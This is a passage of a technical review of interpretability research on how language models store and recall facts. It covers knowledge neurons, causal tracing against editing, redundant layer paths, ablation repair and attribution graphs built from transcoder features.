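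Attention heads carry information about the relation too, and the number of heads that do so may vary by relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the relation from the outputs of individual heads. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were correct about 90% of the time. The probes relied on a few heads for some relations and on many for others, but Popovič and Färber caution that this difference is a property of the probes, not of the model.

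### Changes during training

A model learns more facts as training goes on, so its checkpoints offer an indirect test of growth. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed OLMo-7B through about 40 checkpoints, using 160 facts from 10 relations. For each token, they traced back from the output and kept the heads and MLP layers whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then assigned each component the broadest role that it met:

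- general, if it contributed across all the tokens of the sentences
- entity, if it contributed to subjects and answers
- relation-answer, if it contributed to the answers for one relation
- fact-answer, if it contributed only to the answers for particular facts

| Attention heads | First checkpoint | End of the period studied |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
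| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model has 1,024 heads, so the active share rose from 11% to 41%. General heads remained the largest group, but fact-answer heads grew ninefold. This fits a model that starts with shared components and adds specialized ones. Li and Subramani similarly found that, in a smaller OLMo model, examples of a task shared most components within the first 32 billion tokens of training and fewer later.

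A component counts as "relation-answer" if its average contribution to a relation's answers is above 0.1. Most of the relations have fewer than 20 facts, and in those a head passes the threshold by contributing fully to just two facts, so the label doesn't mean that a head contributes across the whole relation. The growth in the number of active heads also doesn't show that new facts required more heads, because the model was improving at everything else at the same time.

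Fact-answer heads changed most during training. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, their overlap with the final model's fact-answer heads was only about 0.2. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign of high turnover, but most of the training took place after that checkpoint, which had been trained on 838 billion tokens, compared with 2.7 trillion for the final model. MLP layers kept their roles more consistently than heads. This doesn't show that facts stay in the same place, because the neurons that matter within an MLP layer can change while the layer as a whole stays active.

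The model also learned some kinds of facts sooner than others. It reached 80% accuracy on relations whose answers are places after about 100 billion tokens, and on those whose answers are people's names after about 290 billion. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of prominent people in the training data, which gives the model more candidates to choose from.

### What measurement would decide the point

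None of these studies measures how the circuit grows as facts are added, though this would be more informative than the overlap between pairs of facts. Suppose recalling each fact takes 50 neurons, 10 of which are used for every fact. In one model, the other 40 are unique to the fact. In another, they come from a common pool of 200, in a different combination each time. Any two facts overlap by 11% in the first model and about 22% in the second, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. But recalling a hundred facts takes 4,010 neurons in the first model and 210 in the second.

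A good test would therefore be to find the smallest set of neurons and heads that recalls 100 facts together, then 200, 400 and so on, at the same level of faithfulness. Searching for one set that covers all the facts would avoid mistaking different routes to the same answer for growth in the set. The facts should be hard to guess from the names, and the baseline should stay the same. Repeating each search several times would show how much of the variation is noise.

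The circuit must eventually grow as it covers more facts, because unrelated facts can't be compressed below a minimum size and each weight can hold only a limited amount of information. Which components account for the growth is an open question. If the three-step view is right, the number of attention heads should level off while the number of early MLP neurons keeps increasing. If the number of heads also kept increasing, even for new subjects with familiar relations, extraction would not be a general procedure.

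A growing set of neurons could still reflect either separate storage or an associative memory. To tell them apart, researchers could ablate the neurons that matter most for one fact and test recall of all the other facts. If facts are stored separately, the model should still recall the others. In a Hebbian associative memory, recall should get slightly worse for many facts, with the largest drops for those whose subject vectors resemble the first fact's.

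## Whether each fact has a single place in the model

Facts about different subjects could use different components and still each have a single place in the model. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an early claim of this kind in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each of its 36,864 MLP neurons, they raised the activation at the blank from zero to its normal value and used the gradients along the way to estimate how much the neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of a fact and called them knowledge neurons.

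Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none. The counts are small partly because they adjusted a threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. That is a large effect for about four neurons, but most of the probability remained.

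A newer version of the claim assigns a neuron to each subject instead of each fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" through seven models and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the subject's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known subjects. When they multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3, their measure of recall fell from 1 to 0.12 for Obama and only to 0.996 for Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a selective effect like this.

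They then replaced the name with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over subjects, and activated the subject's neuron there. A right answer appeared among the top five tokens for 63% of the questions the model could answer from the name, compared with 2% when they activated another subject's neuron. But they chose the strength of the activation separately for each subject, from a range of up to 200 times the natural difference from the average. The experiment therefore shows what a neuron can do when activated strongly, and it may not do this normally.

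The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families. Some of the neurons may also respond to part of a name, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a neuron. A neuron that identifies Obama is not where the model stores any particular fact about him. Yona and colleagues suggest that these neurons give access to facts that the model stores in a distributed way. In Pythia-2.8B, Google DeepMind's team found that different facts about Michael Jordan depended on largely different neurons, so some models may lack such access points.

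### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be

If causal tracing shows which layer holds a fact, that layer should be the best one to edit. Meng and colleagues had used tracing results averaged across facts to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completed correctly.

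They measured two quantities for each fact at nine layers. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. The rewrite score was how far an edit raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

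These figures partly reflect how well the edits worked. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, and the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The high scores are also puzzling, because edits worked at layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact.

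Tracing looks more reliable when results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing and editing both point to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, in ordinary models and in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Tracing could still identify the right region for facts in general but not for a particular fact. Its result for a single fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three prompts was used.

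### Finding the layers that a fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg asked which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can answer. They define a minimal attribute-computation path as a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer, but is no longer enough if any layer is removed. A different path with fewer layers may still exist.

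Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first freeze the vector at the name after some layer and feed it unchanged to every higher layer, an operation they call lock. Locking an early vector gives a useless answer such as "The". The path has to end at the earliest layer where locking still gives "German", which is layer 9 in this example.

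The next operation, isolate, tests which of the earlier layers the model can do without:

1. Run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it completes with "English", and save the vectors at his name.
2. Run the Merkel prompt, but feed the embedding of her name directly into a higher layer. Give the layers below it Gates's vectors. If the answer is still "German", the model does not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.
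3. Find the largest jump that works. In the example, jumping to layer 5 gives "English" and jumping to layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 is the first step of the path.
4. Look for the largest jump from the output of layer 4. This leads to layer 8, and layers 5 to 7 now receive Gates's vectors.
5. Continue until locking the output of the latest step gives "German".

Using Gates's vectors makes the test strict because attention at the end of the prompt can read the name in any layer, and in the skipped layers it now reads Gates instead of Merkel.

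Hochman and colleagues applied this to 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts in each of two models. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer they had identified with lock, and often found an alternative path through deeper layers.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean end layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
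| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean end layer of alternative paths | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Facts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

Not counting the embedding, the average LLaMA path has about five layers and the average Qwen path about seven. (The two Qwen figures of 7.97 measure different things and are equal only by coincidence.) Paths are therefore short compared with the whole model, but they rarely have only one layer.

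A hybrid path joins the early steps of the original path to the later steps of the alternative. For about a third of the facts, at least one hybrid path gave the right answer. The original and alternative paths can't be completely separate procedures for these facts, because layers from one can continue work begun by the other's layers.

### Why the final vector often isn't enough

The path seems to do more than load "German" into the vector at Merkel's name, because the last vector on the path is often not enough for the rest of the model to recall the fact. Hochman and colleagues gave that vector to all higher layers while every earlier layer received Gates's vectors. LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. With alternative paths, both models failed on about 77%.

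One reason is that other positions take information from the name while the model is still processing it. A head in layer 3 may copy something about Merkel to the word "is", too early for the final vector to replace that information. To check this, the researchers gave a layer in the path Gates's vectors but restored its normal output at Merkel's name. Processing at the name could then continue as usual, while later positions received information about Gates in that layer. For 50.1% of LLaMA's original paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass correct information to later positions. These paths were also longer, averaging 7.4 steps in LLaMA compared with 4.4 for the rest.

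About 15% of all paths needed correct information at later positions as early as layer 0, before the attribute should be available. In these paths, the heads may be passing on the name itself, like the heads that carry a country's name to the end of the prompt in GPT-2. If so, a path at the name would not contain the whole recall process.

Gates's vectors may also cause some of the failures by promoting "English". When the researchers removed Gates entirely and put the final Merkel vector into every layer, LLaMA still failed on 37% of the facts and Qwen on 63%. These failures do not rule out interference in the earlier test, because early layers do not normally receive such a processed vector and may handle it badly.

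### Why edits work in so many layers

Hochman and colleagues use their paths to explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall requires several transformations of the name's vector, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, even in a layer that does not hold the fact. They did not edit any models to test this. If they are right, edits to a given fact should work better in layers on its path than in layers the path skips.

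It also doesn't easily explain why edits work at late layers. ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J, whereas most paths in LLaMA and Qwen end in the early or middle layers. Unless GPT-J's paths are much longer, an edit that late would come after the necessary transformations. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit can override what other layers contribute. They say that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

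Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an edit could work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its output weights must ignore many patterns of neuron activity. Suppose a layer's activity has two coordinates and its output weights ignore the first. The Eiffel Tower produces (−1, 0) and the Colosseum produces (1, 0), so the layer's output is the same for both.

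Suppose we now patch the Colosseum's activity into the Eiffel Tower run, but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two activities differ by 2 in the first coordinate, so the patch adds 1 to each coordinate, which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate was 0 for both landmarks and is now 1. If the output weights turn that into support for "Rome", the patch changes the answer through a pathway that neither prompt normally uses.

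Makelov and colleagues found directions like this for real facts. Patching along them changed the answer, but patching the layer's entire activity had almost no effect. They also showed that ROME edits in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL are approximately equivalent to interventions along one direction. An edit can therefore create a new route to an answer without changing the stored fact.

There is also direct evidence that the old fact survives editing. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited many facts, for example changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask that removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On edits not used in training, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases, across three models and two editing methods. The mask can't be supplying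 answers for facts it wasn't trained on, so the model must still have them.

According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so much that the original fact no longer reaches the output. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer is where the fact was stored. The mismatch between editing and tracing results also doesn't show that the fact had no single place in the model.

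### What a path does not show

The search for paths is greedy: it takes the largest possible jump at each step and never reconsiders it. A large first jump may force several small steps later, making the path longer than if the first jump had been smaller. The search can also miss alternatives, so Hochman and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on redundancy. However, they count any path that differs from the original as an alternative, even if the two share layers.

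Whole layers are also coarse units. Two paths through the same layer may use different neurons, and a layer can be necessary without storing anything about the subject. It may combine "Angela" with "Merkel", or convert a vector into a form that the next layer can use. So the finding that five layers are necessary does not show that all five store the fact in their weights.

Some layers may be necessary because they correct others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the two contributions partly cancelled, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where most of the original paths lie. If a layer mainly removes part of what the previous layer wrote,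 skipping it could make the answer wrong even though it holds no fact.

The example has another problem, since "Angela Merkel" sounds German. Saynova and colleagues judged that many correct answers to CounterFact prompts probably rely on clues like this. A path that leads to "German" may therefore use a rule about names, and an alternative path may be a different way of guessing. Repeating the search with facts that can't be guessed from names would show how much of the redundancy remains.

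It is also unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths. Locking the vector after an early layer leaves the answer intact, so the deeper layers aren't needed at the name when the original path works. Hochman and colleagues accept that the alternatives may be leftovers from training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest Merkel vector instead of Gates's, alternative paths in LLaMA ended at layer 17.73 on average, up from 13.93.

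### Repair after ablation

In a related kind of redundancy, later components make up for one that researchers remove. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with outputs from other prompts, then measured how later layers' direct contributions to the top answer's logit changed.

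Ablating an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an ablation removed 10 points, later layers would restore about 7, and someone who measured only the output would see a loss of about 3.

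This compensation happened at the end of the prompt, where the model extracts the answer, whereas the alternative paths involve the subject's name, so it doesn't show that those paths switch on when the original one fails. A second attention layer that supplies "German" may be a backup, but an MLP layer that stops suppressing "German" isn't a second source for it. McGrath and colleagues found that the MLP response accounted for more of the repair at deeper layers, and for almost all of it when they ablated layer 23 of 32.

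Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair is of the suppressing kind. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing this signal, they weakened and reversed it in steps. Let λ be 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component was then close to a straight line:

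contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. If a component were a backup that switches on after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise at some point. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 fitted a line with a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which means they oppose the signal in every run, in proportion to its strength.

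Suppose an early neuron adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 6, for a net gain of 4. Removing the early neuron also removes the later one's subtraction, so the score falls by only 4. The other 6 points appear to have been repaired, even though the model has no second copy of the information. Ahmad and colleagues tested true-or-false judgments, so their experiments do not show how much of the repair in ordinary recall works this way. They do show that the size of a repair does not measure how much of a fact the model stores elsewhere.

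### Telling spread from redundancy

A fact can be spread over layers without being redundant. In the phone book split into seven volumes, for example, losing one volume makes every number incomplete. Two full copies of the phone book are redundant but not spread, since either one is enough to look up any number. A model could also store two copies of a fact, each spread over several layers, which is roughly what the title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* suggests.

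A fact may also have different places in the model for different question formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the heads and neurons necessary to recall one fact in one format, such as an open question or multiple choice. They trained a mask to find each set and did not let the sets for different formats overlap. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy in its own format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

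The masks don't prove that the model stores the fact separately for each format, because the training objective rewarded sets that could be separated. The sets could also carry the answer without storing it. Elhelo and colleagues provide evidence from the model's training that doesn't depend on the masks. They followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 checkpoints and looked for facts that it could already recall in one format. Even when the model was competent in a second format, it failed to recall the fact in that format by the expected checkpoint in 47.9% of the cases tested. Such failures should be rare if both formats drew on a common store.

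Removing the set for one format harms recall in that format, so the separate sets are not spare copies. They could still act as backups when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In a test on landmarks with Gemma-2-9B, removing a format's own set lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

To find out whether a fact is spread over layers, researchers would have to separate storage from general processing. They could replace the MLP output of each layer on Merkel's path, one layer at a time, with its average over many people's names, which would remove what the layer adds specifically for Merkel. If the model still answered correctly, that layer would not be an essential source of the fact. If replacing any one of several layers made the model fail, the fact would depend on processing specific to Merkel in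 all of them. Researchers could then look for the neurons responsible, to distinguish stored facts from steps that only transform the name.

Testing for redundancy requires removing components in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows why in the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Eight known backup heads ranked low when the researchers ablated one head at a time, but near the top when they measured how much each head's importance grew after they removed the main heads. For facts, Elhelo and colleagues propose finding one set of components that is necessary and sufficient, then excluding it and searching for another. Ideally, removing either set alone would leave recall intact, and removing both would destroy it.

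Such a test would also have to rule out suppression. Researchers could weaken the main set in steps and check whether the second set supplies the answer or only stops suppressing it. They could then measure how much the second set contributes in an ordinary run. If it contributes nothing, the model has a spare route to the fact but does not normally use it.

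## Whether learned features make the lookup readable

Google DeepMind's team examined the athlete lookup one neuron at a time. But if the model stores its facts in superposition, single neurons are the wrong units, and most would look like random mixtures even if the lookup were simple when described in other units. To search for better units, researchers now train a second network to represent a model's activity with a small number of active features, each of which ideally has one meaning.

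The team discussed such tools in 2023 but had not tried them. It expected them to find features for first names, surnames and sports, and thought a very large set might also include one for each person, such as "is Michael Jordan". It did not expect many features for meaningful groups of people, and it did not expect the features to explain how the MLP weights compute one feature from another. A feature spread over many neurons passes through each neuron's nonlinear function, so a researcher would still have to understand every neuron in the layer.

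### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, such as the residual stream at "Jordan", and tries to rebuild it from features:

a = σ(W_enc x + b)

x ≈ W_dec a

Each entry of the vector a is the activation of one feature, b is a constant vector, and σ sets weak values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

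An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore stand in for the layer, and its features connect directly to features elsewhere. This avoids the team's objection by replacing the neurons rather than explaining them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. This design is based on the idea that a meaningful feature can persist across layers while changing form, according to *CLT-Forge* (2026).

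Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features to study the 18-layer model that recalls Michael Jordan's sport. About 88 features were active per token. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers, the top prediction matched the original model's in about half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict, but errors also accumulated from layer to layer.

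### The graph for Michael Jordan

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed "error nodes", so that the output is exactly right again. They also freeze the attention weights. The effect of one feature on another is then linear:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a basketball feature, it contributes 3 to that feature's input. These contributions form an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the answer. The graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and edges and group similar features by hand.

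In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature at the name is of the kind that Google DeepMind's team had expected. It is in layer 1, the model's first layer with an MLP, and already detects the pair "Michael Jordan". But the researchers grouped it with features for "Michael", features for other celebrities and features that also respond to unrelated things, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The group activates basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the basketball features strongly affected the answer, which supports their role as an intermediate step.

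Ameisen and colleagues do not discuss how much of the Jordan graph consists of error. For another short prompt, about telephone interviews, they report a replacement score of 0.61, which means that 61% of the influence on the answer can be traced through features back to the prompt. The other 39% comes from error nodes, which have no explanation.

The layer 1 feature seems to conflict with the athlete study, in which the lookup built up over several layers. The studies used different models, but the tool may also explain the discrepancy. When several layers strengthen the same information in turn, a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of them with one early feature, so a gradual lookup can look like a single step. In a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained on single layers produced a chain of seven Copenhagen steps, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.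 The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that its causal structure differs from the model's.

Interventions only partly resolve this. With attention frozen, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct link between two features, so the useful test is whether effects further along match the graph. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The same disturbance produced similar responses in the replacement network and the original model one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the responses diverged increasingly after that.

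### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball." When they asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had invented, it apologized and said it could not find him.

The graphs suggest the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. Features for Michael Jordan activate broader features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group.

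When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The graph therefore seems to capture only part of the mechanism.

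This mechanism works for many names and has a short description, but it controls whether the model answers, not which answer it gives. The model can therefore answer and be wrong. For example, when asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, it weakly activated several of the same known-answer features and named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not US states also worked, though some had to be activated more strongly. The later steps can evidently take any of these places as input, so the features are a readable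 connection between one lookup and the next. They do not show why Texas leads to Austin, which is the stored fact itself. These examples are also selected successes, since the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) applied attribution graphs to many facts by editing one fact at a time in Gemma-2-2B and comparing the graphs before and after each edit. The edits used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. Both graphs used the same 426,000-feature transcoder so that each feature kept its label.

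Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome removed features from the graph that respond to "Louvre Museum in Paris" and to the French Revolution, and added features for Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. None of the features described means "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They represent places and things associated with them, and other facts can use them too. Across 25 edits, the highest-ranked French feature appeared only in the four that involved France.

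But a single edit changed far more than these features. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited graph were new, and 27.2% of the original nodes disappeared. Friedman and Song then kept only changes larger than nearly all of those that the same edit caused in prompts about other facts. This reduced the share of new nodes to 14.0% and the share of nodes that disappeared to 3.2%.

They tested the selected features by activating or suppressing them in the unedited model for 24 facts. Single features rarely changed the answer much, because several features share each concept. Together, the top 5% of the selected nodes raised the new answer's logit by 8.16, compared with 4.94 for the same number of nodes chosen by their influence in the graph. The nodes chosen by influence lowered the old answer's logit more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8.

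The edit also made the graphs less complete. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about other facts, so error nodes seem to account for part of the edit's effect. Many of the new features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT had written. Since the original fact can survive an edit, this kind of comparison is better evidence of how the model represents Paris and Rome than of where it stored the tower's location.

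### Facts as links between features

Beckmann argues that once a model has a feature for Michael Jordan and another for basketball players, the fact that Jordan plays basketball could simply be the connection between them. In Beckmann's idealized MLP, the first matrix combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, and the nonlinear function removes weak activations. The second matrix then multiplies the combined feature by its weights, which activates "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the simplest case, each fact is a single weight, which remains in the model even when no prompt mentions Jordan.

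Superposition seems to undermine this, because a feature that is spread over many neurons has no single weight of its own. Beckmann replies that the association then holds between directions. If k is the direction for Michael Jordan among the neurons, v the direction for basketball players in the output, and W the second matrix, the strength of the link is

link = v · (W k)

This is algebraically correct, but it assigns a number to every pair of directions, including pairs that correspond to no fact. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the strongest millionth of positive links, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. These links are probably interference. They do no harm if nothing triggers them, but because of them, nobody can identify a model's facts just by listing its largest weights.

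Ameisen and colleagues got more interpretable links when they weighted each one by how often its two features were active together. But this makes the list of links depend partly on text statistics, and Michael Jordan and basketball would occur together in text anyway. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) also relies on text. It uses autoencoders to label a transcoder's inputs and outputs, and draws links between concepts based on evidence in particular passages.

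Beckmann's reply also concerns only the second matrix. The athlete lookup was hard to explain because of the earlier step, in which several layers have to detect the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan".

To separate recall from the ordinary combining of features, Beckmann proposes a ratio for each output feature, which has yet to be tested on a trained model:

ratio = largest incoming weight / sum of all incoming weights

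The ratio uses the weights' absolute values. A ratio near 1 would indicate recall, and a ratio near 0 would indicate combination. This would misclassify many facts. If 500 players all have equal links to "plays basketball", the ratio is 1/500, even though the model recalls the sport from one name at a time. Beckmann also mentions a version that multiplies each weight by its input's current activation, which would solve the problem because the ratio would be 1 when only Jordan's feature is active.

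### Sorting weights by curvature

A different approach sorts the weights by how widely the model uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how sharply a model's loss curves upwards when its weights move slightly in a given direction, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. For a single memorized passage, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because a small change ruins the recitation. Averaged over many texts, however, the loss curves less in these directions than in those the model uses widely, as Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their averages are 0.1 and 1, so the narrowly used direction looks flatter.

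The method edits an MLP matrix W in four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens, and record the matrix's inputs and the gradients of the loss at its output.
2. Find the main directions v_j among the inputs and u_i among the gradients, with their strengths μ_j and λ_i.
3. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, and estimate the curvature for each term as λ_i μ_j.
4. Keep the terms with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

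The sum in the third step resembles a Hebbian memory, but its terms come from patterns of activity across many texts and do not correspond to single facts.

Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the total curvature.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
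| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Factual recall therefore depends on narrowly used weights more than reading an answer from a supplied text does, but much less than recitation does. The average also combines very different results for different relations. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by only a few points. In general, accuracy fell most on relations whose subjects and attributes seldom appear together in text. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps also failed on chief executives.

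This suggests that common relations rely more on widely shared weights. It doesn't show that each chief executive has separate weights, because the edit removed a large, mixed set of weights that arithmetic also needed. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by testing where an edit best suppressed recitation. Those layers come long after the early ones that seem to do most of the lookup for athletes, so the edit may have damaged a later step of recall.

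### A shorter description or a readable table

If each athlete has one feature, describing the 1,500 facts takes 1,500 links from features to the three sports, plus a way to recognize each name. This is the original table with readable entries. A researcher could find and check the entry for Michael Jordan, which is not possible with the neurons, but that entry would not help them work out the one for Babe Ruth.

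Features shorten the description only for attributes that many facts share. If 500 players share a sport, a league, a country and a profession, linking each player to all four takes 2,000 links. Linking each player to one "NBA player" feature, and that feature to the four attributes, takes 504. Features for France or for known people probably save space in a similar way. The model still has to store a separate link from each name to its group.

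Real transcoders are also much larger than the models they describe. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features has about 14 billion weights, more than five times as many as the model. Making a transcoder larger reduces its error but tends to split features into narrower ones. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, and individual features became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder has broader features but leaves more of the model's computation in error nodes, probably including its recall of facts about obscure people.

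Learned features make the lookup of a single fact easier to read. A few dozen active transcoder features can replace tens of thousands of neurons, and a researcher can follow most of the important steps from the name to the answer. But the graph is small because it leaves out every feature that is inactive on that prompt, and those features contain the rest of the lookup table.
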